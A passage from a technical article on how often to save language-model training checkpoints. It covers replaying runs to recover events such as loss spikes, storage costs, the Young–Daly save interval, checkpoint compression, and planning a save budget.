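Ai2 came closer to a true replay when it retrained OLMo 2 1B from the original starting weights. It saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for 37,000 steps, or about 78 billion tokens. Ai2 warns that these checkpoints are not identical to those of the first run, because large training systems do not give exactly the same result twice.

Rounding is one reason a rerun can differ from the original run. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 is lost to rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. Training programs add up gradients from many processors, and the order of the additions can vary between runs. The resulting differences are tiny at first, but they carry into every later update and can grow.

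Ai2 says only that performance may differ slightly. Anyone can check this at the three trained checkpoints that both releases share. For a study of induction heads, it would be useful to compare prefix-matching scores at those steps. Similar scores would show that the two runs match on this measure at the shared checkpoints, but the runs could still differ at other steps.

The restart began at step 0, but its first trained save, at step 1,000, probably came too late to capture the onset of induction heads. At about 2.1 million tokens per step, the onset law predicts that the rise begins between steps 330 and 390. Training from step 0 to step 1,000 again and saving every 10 steps would add only 100 checkpoints. The restart's saves are more useful for changes between steps 1,000 and 10,000, where the original release has few checkpoints or none.

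### Repeated spikes in K2-Horizon

The K2 Team replayed many short stretches of its flagship model's training to get rid of loss spikes, not to study them. Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team restarted from the checkpoint at step 199,500 ten times. Six of those attempts reached step 199,538, and in five of the six the loss spiked between steps 199,538 and 199,542.

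The team then went back to step 196,000, and this time the model passed the same point without a spike. Four later restarts from step 199,500 also passed it without a spike, presumably starting from the new checkpoint that this branch had saved there. If the batches were the same each time, the data alone cannot have caused the spike, and the old checkpoint must have been in a state that made a spike likely.

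More spikes followed near step 200,520, and the team restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times. Training got past that stretch only after the team went back to step 200,000. The long spike at step 84,114 also disappeared when the team resumed from step 82,001.

| Restart from step | Distance to the earlier spike | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 200,500 | About 20 steps | Repeated spikes, over forty restarts |
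| 199,500 (old checkpoint) | About 40 steps | Five of six spiked |
| 200,000 | About 520 steps | Training got past the stretch |
| 82,001 | 2,113 steps | No spike |
| 196,000 | About 3,540 steps | No spike |

Spikes recurred when training restarted a few dozen steps before them, but not when it restarted hundreds or thousands of steps before. This would be expected if small differences between runs need time to grow. But the sample is small, and it is biased because the team kept restarting from further back until the spike didn't return. Even if the six attempts were independent, five spikes out of six would be compatible with a true probability of recurrence from 36 to nearly 100 percent.

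The replayed spikes also seem to have come about 15 steps earlier than the original, though the difference could be smaller if step 199,555 was the peak of the original spike and not its start. A replay that saves a checkpoint at every step can therefore show how such a spike develops, but the step at which it begins applies only to that replay.

### Which events a replay can recover

Replay should work well for lasting structures that form at a similar point in every run, such as induction heads. Small differences at the start should not prevent these structures from forming or change the timing much. Even a replay from weights alone is likely to show them forming, and a new run can show how they usually form.

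Reproducing a loss spike requires a full checkpoint from shortly before it. The K2 Team saved every 250 steps, so the last checkpoint before a spike was on average 125 steps earlier. Replaying from the checkpoints that the team kept long-term would start about 2,500 steps before a spike on average, and the two spikes that the team tried to reproduce from more than 2,000 steps away did not recur. A new run is even less likely to reproduce the spike, as only two of the ten Pythia-410M runs had loss spikes.

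It is less clear whether rerunning training would recover temporary drops in ability, like the 3.7-billion-weight K2-Horizon model's drop on two benchmarks, because nobody seems to have tried it. If that drop was real, its end should be easier to recover than its beginning. Researchers could continue training from the step 20,000 checkpoint, which is already inside the drop, and see how soon the scores return to their earlier level. To see the drop begin, they would have to start from an earlier checkpoint, and the drop might not happen again.

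In all these cases, several replays are better than one. If the event appears every time at nearly the same step, it probably happened there in the original run too. If it appears only sometimes, the replays can still show how such an event develops. If it never appears, it may still have happened in the original run, as the long spike at step 84,114 did.

### Why averaging two checkpoints does not fill the gap

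Averaging the weights of two checkpoints is far cheaper than replaying the steps between them. It produces a model that can be tested like any other, and different proportions give a whole series of models:

w(α) = (1 − α) × w(start) + α × w(end), with α from 0 to 1

These models lie on a straight line between the two checkpoints, but training rarely follows a straight line. For example, the two-weight model used earlier to explain loss spikes has a loss of ½ × (w1 × w2 − 1)², so the settings (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both have a loss of zero. Training could move from one to the other with the loss at zero all the way, but their average, (1.25, 1.25), has a loss of 0.16.

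An average can also be better than anything the run produced. The settings (1, 1.1) and (1, 0.9) lie on opposite sides of the valley, each with a loss of 0.005, and their average lies exactly on the floor. The K2 Team used this effect in *K2-Horizon*. The flagship model ended pre-training with the learning rate still at its peak, so the team averaged four checkpoints, taken 1,500 steps apart, to get much the same benefit as lowering the learning rate. The averaged model was a good starting point for the next stage, although the run itself never produced it.

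Averages also cannot show when a change happened, because the formula uses only the two end points. Suppose one run forms an induction head at step 1,100 and another at step 1,900, and both have the same weights at steps 1,000 and 2,000. Their averages would be identical for every value of α.

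## Choosing how often to save under a storage budget

Rerunning training can recover some missing steps, but researchers who want to study the original run need checkpoints from it. The number they can keep depends mainly on the model's size. A few disks could hold a checkpoint from every 250th training step of a model with a billion weights, while the same schedule for the largest K2-Horizon model would take more than a petabyte.

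### Bytes per checkpoint

A weight stored as a 16-bit number takes 2 bytes. A complete checkpoint, with 32-bit weights and AdamW's two running averages, takes 12 bytes per weight, or 14 if the program also stores a 16-bit copy of the weights.

| Model | Weights | 16-bit weights only | Complete, at 12 bytes per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 405 million | 0.8 GB | 4.9 GB |
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 1.08 billion | 2.2 GB | 13 GB |
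| BLOOM | 176 billion | 353 GB | 2.1 TB |
| K2-Horizon flagship | 379 billion | 758 GB | 4.6 TB |

The number format can matter as much as the save frequency. Waddington and Constantinescu (2025), in *Lossless Compression for LLM Tensor Incremental Snapshots*, examined the public checkpoints of six models, totaling more than 28 tebibytes. About half of that came from one 7-billion-weight OLMo model with 558 checkpoints, all stored as 32-bit numbers. Storing them as 16-bit numbers would have halved the space they took.

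Rounding weights to 16 bits loses some information. In bfloat16, the most common 16-bit format for training, a weight near 0.02 can change only in jumps of about 0.00012. A typical update to the K2-Horizon flagship at its peak learning rate is about a quarter of that, so most weights of that size would look unchanged from one step to the next. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) reports the same effect over whole stages of further training. In a model with 1 billion weights, 48 percent of the stored values were identical before and after.

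This rounding should barely affect benchmark or prefix-matching scores, but it does affect measurements of how far the weights moved between two close checkpoints. Researchers who want those measurements should store 32-bit weights for that part of training.

### The cost of writing and the cost of keeping

Writing a checkpoint takes time only once, but the checkpoint takes up storage until it is deleted. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives figures for both from a large training run on a cluster of 504 processors. For most of the run, training paused for an estimated 18 seconds every 133.5 minutes to save a checkpoint, or 0.22 percent of the time. Over 55 days, however, stored data grew from 450 to 963 terabytes, mostly because of checkpoints.

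Estimates of storage cost vary widely because storage prices do. *ExCP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the 154 checkpoints of the largest Pythia model take up about 11 terabytes and cost $5,000 a month to store. That size assumes about 6 bytes per weight; at 12 bytes, it would be 22 terabytes. The estimate works out to about 45 cents per gigabyte per month, while ordinary cloud object storage has typically cost around 2 cents. At 2 cents, storing the weights alone, which take up 3.7 terabytes, would cost less than $100 a month.

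### The Young–Daly formula

For recovery from failures, engineers have a standard formula for the save interval. Let W be the time that training pauses for each save, M the average time between failures, and T the interval between saves. The fraction of time lost is about

W/T + T/(2M)

The first term is the time spent on saving. The second is the work that has to be repeated, because a failure comes on average halfway between two saves. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

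T = √(2 × W × M)

*SPARe* (2026) credits the formula to Young (1974) and Daly (2006), and Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give a short derivation. On the 504-processor cluster, training jobs failed every 56.2 hours on average, so the best interval was

√(2 × 18 seconds × 202,320 seconds) ≈ 2,700 seconds, or 45 minutes

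Saving that often would have reduced the total overhead from 2.2 percent of the time to 1.3 percent, so being off by a factor of three added less than one percentage point.

Only the pause counts as W, because most of the writing can happen in the background while training continues. The best interval also depends on the size of the cluster because, according to *SPARe*, the time between failures in large jobs shrinks in proportion to the number of processors. *MoFa* (2025) cites 419 unexpected failures in 54 days for Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 processors. That is about one failure every three hours, and with an 18-second pause the best interval would be 11 minutes.

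Developers use this calculation. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) derives the same formula from the number of failures per day and gives a save interval of 48 minutes for Ling-1T, a model with a trillion weights. *Leto* (2026) expresses the formula in training steps instead of minutes.

The formula does not account for what the model is learning. If each step takes 10 seconds, a 45-minute interval is 270 steps, both at step 500, when induction heads may be forming, and at step 100,000, when changes are mostly slow. Faster storage or less reliable processors could produce more early checkpoints, but only as a side effect.

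The formula also doesn't cover how long to keep a checkpoint. Recovery needs only the latest good copy, plus a few older ones in case a failure happens during a save or goes unnoticed for a while. Each save on the 504-processor cluster wrote about 1.3 terabytes. If the team had saved every 45 minutes and kept everything, the main phase of training alone would have added about 1,800 terabytes, which was all the free space when the 55 days began.

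### What the K2 Team kept

The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps but usually kept only one milestone every 5,000. The table uses the file sizes in *K2-Horizon* to show how much storage the weights alone would take under different checkpoint rules during pre-training.

| Model | Pre-training steps | Every 250 steps | Every 5,000 steps | 20 extra early saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 5.3 TB | 0.26 TB | 0.04 TB |
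| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 44 TB | 2.2 TB | 0.2 TB |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 79 TB | 4.0 TB | 0.4 TB |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 308 TB | 15 TB | 1.4 TB |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 330 TB | 17 TB | 1.5 TB |
| 375B flagship | 450,000 | 1,364 TB | 68 TB | 15 TB |

Deleting checkpoints of the 0.9B model saved little storage. All 2,400 sets of weights would fit on one or two large hard drives, and keeping them would have let researchers date changes 20 times as precisely as they can from the milestones.

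The flagship can't realistically keep every checkpoint, but it could keep a few early ones. The milestone rule keeps nothing before step 5,000. Twenty log-spaced saves between steps 50 and 5,000, each at 1.26 times the step number of the previous one, would add 22 percent to the storage for milestones.

The team could also have improved its deletion rule, with almost no extra storage, by keeping the saves on either side of each milestone until the benchmark results came in. For the 3.7B model, whose scores dropped briefly during mid-training, the two extra saves would have taken 20 gigabytes.

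### Lossless compression

Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so storing only the differences between them takes less space. Srinivasan Ashok (2026), in *ULPack*, describes one of the most effective methods so far. It works in four steps:

1. Number all the values that the 16-bit format can represent, in order of size.
2. For each weight, count how many of these values lie between the old checkpoint and the new one.
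3. Store the length of that count in binary digits, using a code that depends on the size of the old weight. Representable values are further apart for large weights, so the same update usually gives a smaller count.
4. Store the leading digits of the count in compressed form and the remaining digits as they are, because those are close to random.

A new checkpoint can be rebuilt exactly from an earlier one and the stored difference between them. Late in BLOOM's training, differences between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart took up 33 percent of the original size. The figure was 42 percent for Amber, another open model, 60 percent for Pythia-70M, and 79 percent for a small BERT model with 32-bit weights. The BLOOM and Amber figures cover only part of each model.

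Closer checkpoints compress better, but not enough to make frequent saving cheap. These are the results for BLOOM around step 90,000:

| Gap between checkpoints | Compressed size of each | Storage per 10,000 steps, in uncompressed checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 steps | 46% | 0.46 |
| 5,000 steps | 42% | 0.83 |
| 1,000 steps | 33% | 3.3 |

Saving ten times as often takes about seven times the storage. Compression saves the least space early in training, when the weights change most. For BLOOM checkpoints 10,000 steps apart, the difference between consecutive checkpoints took 67 percent of the original size at step 20,000 and 46 percent at step 90,000. No result covers the first 10,000 steps of BLOOM, where researchers most need closely spaced checkpoints.

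Other lossless methods give broadly similar results. Waddington and Constantinescu reached about 60 percent with a faster method, and *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) reports as little as 38 percent for late Amber checkpoints.

At single-step gaps the savings are much larger. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BitSnap*, found that only 15 percent of a GPT-2 model's 16-bit weights differed between steps 500 and 501. They store one bit per weight to mark whether it changed, followed by the new values of those that did:

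(1/8 + 0.15 × 2) / 2 ≈ 21 percent of the original size

The method would suit a rolling buffer of recent checkpoints around a loss spike. However, it is lossless only for the 16-bit weights, and many of these appear unchanged because rounding removed small changes.

Storing differences also has a practical drawback, because reading a checkpoint requires rebuilding all those before it in the chain. According to *ZipNN* (2024), recovery from long chains takes too much work. Storing every tenth checkpoint in full limits the chain to nine differences. If each difference takes up 42 percent of the original size, the full copies raise the average checkpoint size to 48 percent. A damaged file then makes later checkpoints unreadable only up to the next full copy.

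Reading speed can matter more than a few percent of space. At the single-processor speed that Srinivasan Ashok measured, decoding one copy of the K2-Horizon flagship would take more than five hours. ZipNN's compressor would take about 15 minutes, but its files were about 9 percent larger in the same test. Both programs could split the work across many processors.

### Lossy compression

The optimizer's state is harder to compress without loss. AdamW's average of recent gradients depends mostly on the last few dozen steps, so its values at checkpoints 1,000 steps apart have little in common. In tests by Li and colleagues, lossless compression reduced complete Pythia-410M checkpoints only from 4.53 to 3.40 gigabytes.

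Their own method reduced them to 0.06 gigabytes, about a seventieth of the original. It sets small weight changes and small optimizer values to zero, then replaces each remaining number with the nearest of 15 typical values. The team trained the model on about a twentieth of Pythia's usual data and restarted from a compressed checkpoint every 5,000 steps. The final model averaged 42.9 on six benchmarks, compared with 43.1 without compression. Setting small weights to zero, instead of small weight changes, cut the average to about 30.

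Such files are good enough to continue training a useful model, but they are a poor record of how the model learned, because a new structure may begin as many small changes, which this method deletes. The benchmarks tested only the finished model, and nobody checked whether the compressed checkpoints gave the same prefix-matching scores or transition times as the originals. Before relying on lossy files, researchers should compute their metrics on both the original and compressed versions of a few checkpoints.

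Lossy checkpoints are also risky for replay. Peng and colleagues say that the loss can jump suddenly when training resumes from heavily pruned checkpoints, and can take hundreds or thousands of steps to recover. Li and colleagues saw only a small increase in loss. Peng and colleagues' gentler method stores the optimizer state as 8-bit numbers, which roughly halves its size, but they still report that it changes the loss after resuming by about 4.5 percent. A loss spike may depend on the exact optimizer state, so checkpoints for replaying one should be stored losslessly.

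### Saving part of a model

Researchers who know which part of a model they want to study can save only that part. In the K2-Horizon flagship, most of the weights belong to groups called experts, and each token uses only a few of these groups. The attention weights make up about 5.4 billion of the 379 billion weights and take up 10.7 gigabytes in 16-bit form. Saving only the attention weights every 250 steps for the whole run would take 19 terabytes, compared with 1,364 terabytes for all the weights.

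Saved attention weights are enough for measures computed from the weights alone, such as the signature of previous-token heads that Li studied in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*. Computing an attention head's prefix-matching score requires every weight up to the head's layer, because the head's input depends on all the layers before it.

Another option is to run the model on a fixed text during training and save its activations, the internal values it computes for each token. Saving one vector per layer for each of 1,000 tokens takes about 750 megabytes in the flagship, a thousandth of the space the weights take. Researchers can later use these vectors to compare checkpoints or test whether a layer contained some piece of information. Without the weights, however, they cannot try a new text, switch off an attention head or resume training.

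When a method needs a lot of text, it is more practical to save the model's weights and compute activations when needed than to save the activations themselves. For 400 million tokens, the activations of a single layer of Pythia-1B would take 1.6 terabytes, about 800 times as much as the model's weights.

### Choosing which checkpoints to analyse

Computing time can limit a study before storage does. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) examines when language models develop internal features for grammar, such as one that detects plural nouns. It uses crosscoders, small networks trained to describe the activations of several checkpoints with one shared list of features, so researchers can tell whether a feature in one checkpoint also exists in another.

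They trained each crosscoder on activations from 400 million tokens of text. Just running that much text through all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B would take about 7 percent of the computation used in the original training. So they first screened the checkpoints with two measures that take less computation, accuracy on subject–verb agreement and the similarity of middle-layer activations between checkpoints. They then chose four checkpoints for each of three models. For Pythia-1B, these were at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, or about steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000.

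The choice worked well for finding which features appeared and disappeared, but it limits how precisely researchers can date them. A feature that is absent at step 512 and present at step 2,000 could have formed at any point in between. Pythia also has a checkpoint at step 1,000, so researchers can return to it later to narrow the range. The screening could also miss a change that affects neither agreement nor the overall similarity of the activations.

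For some questions, many runs with few checkpoints are more useful than one densely saved run. Schürholt, Meynent and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, released more than 60,000 checkpoints from about 2,500 models. Their 264 GPT-2 models have only about five checkpoints each, which suits their purpose because they study transitions between models trained with different settings, not between steps of a single run.

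### Dividing the budget

Developers can plan their saves in six steps:

1. List the events that researchers want to study, such as the formation of induction heads, the response to new data, or loss spikes.
2. Predict when the early ones will begin, and allow a wide margin for error.
3. Decide how wide a bracket is acceptable for each event.
4. Divide the available checkpoints among early saves, even saves, saves around planned changes, and triggered saves.
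5. Keep complete checkpoints, with the optimizer's state, at a few steps from which a replay could start.
6. Log every metric that is cheap enough to compute at each step.

The last step can reduce the number of checkpoints needed. If the program logs the prefix-matching score of every head, researchers can find when that score rose without any saved weights. For a model with 128 heads trained for 143,000 steps, the whole log takes 73 megabytes.

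### A worked budget for a model with 1 billion weights

Suppose a developer has 500 gigabytes to store checkpoints of a model with 1 billion weights. The 16-bit weights take 2 gigabytes, and a complete checkpoint takes 12. The run uses the same batch size, context length and number of steps (143,000) as Pythia, and the developer plans to change the data at step 100,000.

Induction heads probably form between steps 300 and 2,400 in such a run, so the plan is to save densely from step 256 to step 2,560. In that range, each save comes at 1.05 times the step number of the previous one, which puts saves about 20 steps apart near step 400 and 100 steps apart near step 2,000. Later changes are mostly slower, so gaps of up to 2,000 steps are acceptable.

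| Purpose | Saves | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0, then doubling from step 1 to 256 | 10 | 20 GB |
| Factor of about 1.05 to step 2,560 | 48 | 96 GB |
| Factor of about 1.1 to step 20,000 | 22 | 44 GB |
| Every 2,000 steps, and the final step | 62 | 124 GB |
| Doubling gaps after the data change at step 100,000 | 11 | 22 GB |
| Complete checkpoints for replay | 8 | 96 GB |
| Two loss spikes, each with 12 sets of weights and a complete checkpoint | 26 | 72 GB |
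| A stretch of 12 saves at a random time, for comparison with the spikes | 12 | 24 GB |
| Total | 199 | 498 GB |

The complete checkpoints could go at steps 256, 1,000, 2,500, 10,000, 30,000, 60,000, 100,000 and 130,000. Replaying early transitions would then take little compute. Replaying a change near step 98,000 would mean starting from the complete checkpoint at step 60,000 and repeating 27 percent of the run. Researchers who can accept a less exact replay could start from the weights at step 96,000 and rebuild the optimizer's averages.

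Room for two spikes may not be enough. The 0.9B K2-Horizon model had 65 spike episodes in 600,000 steps, and at that rate this run would have about 15. The program could let a larger spike replace a smaller one, or the developer could give up some of the evenly spaced saves. Widening the late gaps from 2,000 to 4,000 steps would free about 60 gigabytes, nearly enough for two more spikes. If the aim is to measure small changes in the weights, the same space would be enough to store 30 of the 48 dense early saves with 32-bit weights.

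Lossless compression might free about 100 gigabytes if every tenth checkpoint is stored in full and the rest as differences that take 60 percent of the original size, as in Pythia-70M late in training. Early saves could compress better or worse, so it is safer to test the method on a short run before counting on the space.

### When nobody knows what to look for

The worked budget puts a third of its regular saves between steps 256 and 2,560 because researchers expect induction heads to form during those steps. Without such an expectation, the best schedule depends on when an unknown event is likely to happen and on which kind of timing error matters.

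Operations researchers have studied a similar problem since the 1960s. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan (1963) considered machines whose failures go unnoticed until someone inspects them. Frequent inspections are expensive, but so are long delays in discovering a failure. Even spacing is best if the risk of failure is constant, but the spacing should vary if the risk does.

Checkpoints differ in that the number of saves is limited in advance. Let f(t) be the probability density of an event at step t, and D(t) the gap between saves there. The average bracket around an event and the number of saves are about

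average bracket = ∫ f(t) × D(t) dt

number of saves = ∫ 1/D(t) dt

For a fixed number of saves, the average bracket is narrowest when the gap between saves, D(t), is proportional to 1/√f(t). Where an event is four times as likely, the gaps should therefore be half as wide.

The best schedule also depends on whether researchers want to minimize the error in steps or as a fraction of the training so far:

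| Assumption about the event | Smallest average error in steps | Smallest average error as a fraction of t |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely at every step | Even spacing | Gaps grow with √t |
| Equally likely at every point on a log scale | Gaps grow with √t | Log spacing |

Even and log spacing are each best under one combination of assumptions. The schedule in between is best under the other two, which makes it a reasonable choice when nobody knows which assumptions hold. To get gaps that grow with √t, save number k out of n should come at step

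T × (k/n)²

where T is the length of the run. With the 142 regular saves of the worked budget, the gaps would be about 110 steps near step 400, 530 near step 10,000 and 1,200 near step 50,000. The worked schedule has gaps of about 20, 1,000 and 2,000 steps at those points. The square-root schedule would show the formation of induction heads in less detail, but would date a change more precisely almost anywhere after step 2,800.

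If the aim is instead to limit the widest possible bracket, even spacing is best whatever the probabilities are. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) proves a similar result for inspections meant to find which stage of a many-stage process affected the outcome. Even spacing is best there if every stage loses information at the same rate. If the rates differ, the inspections should be spaced according to the accumulated loss, which puts them closer together where more is lost.

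A training program could apply the same idea by saving whenever the model's predictions on a fixed text have changed by a set amount since the last checkpoint. Saves would then cluster where the model changed quickly, even if nobody had predicted the change. Some changes would go unnoticed, so the text would have to be diverse and the program would still need some regular saves.
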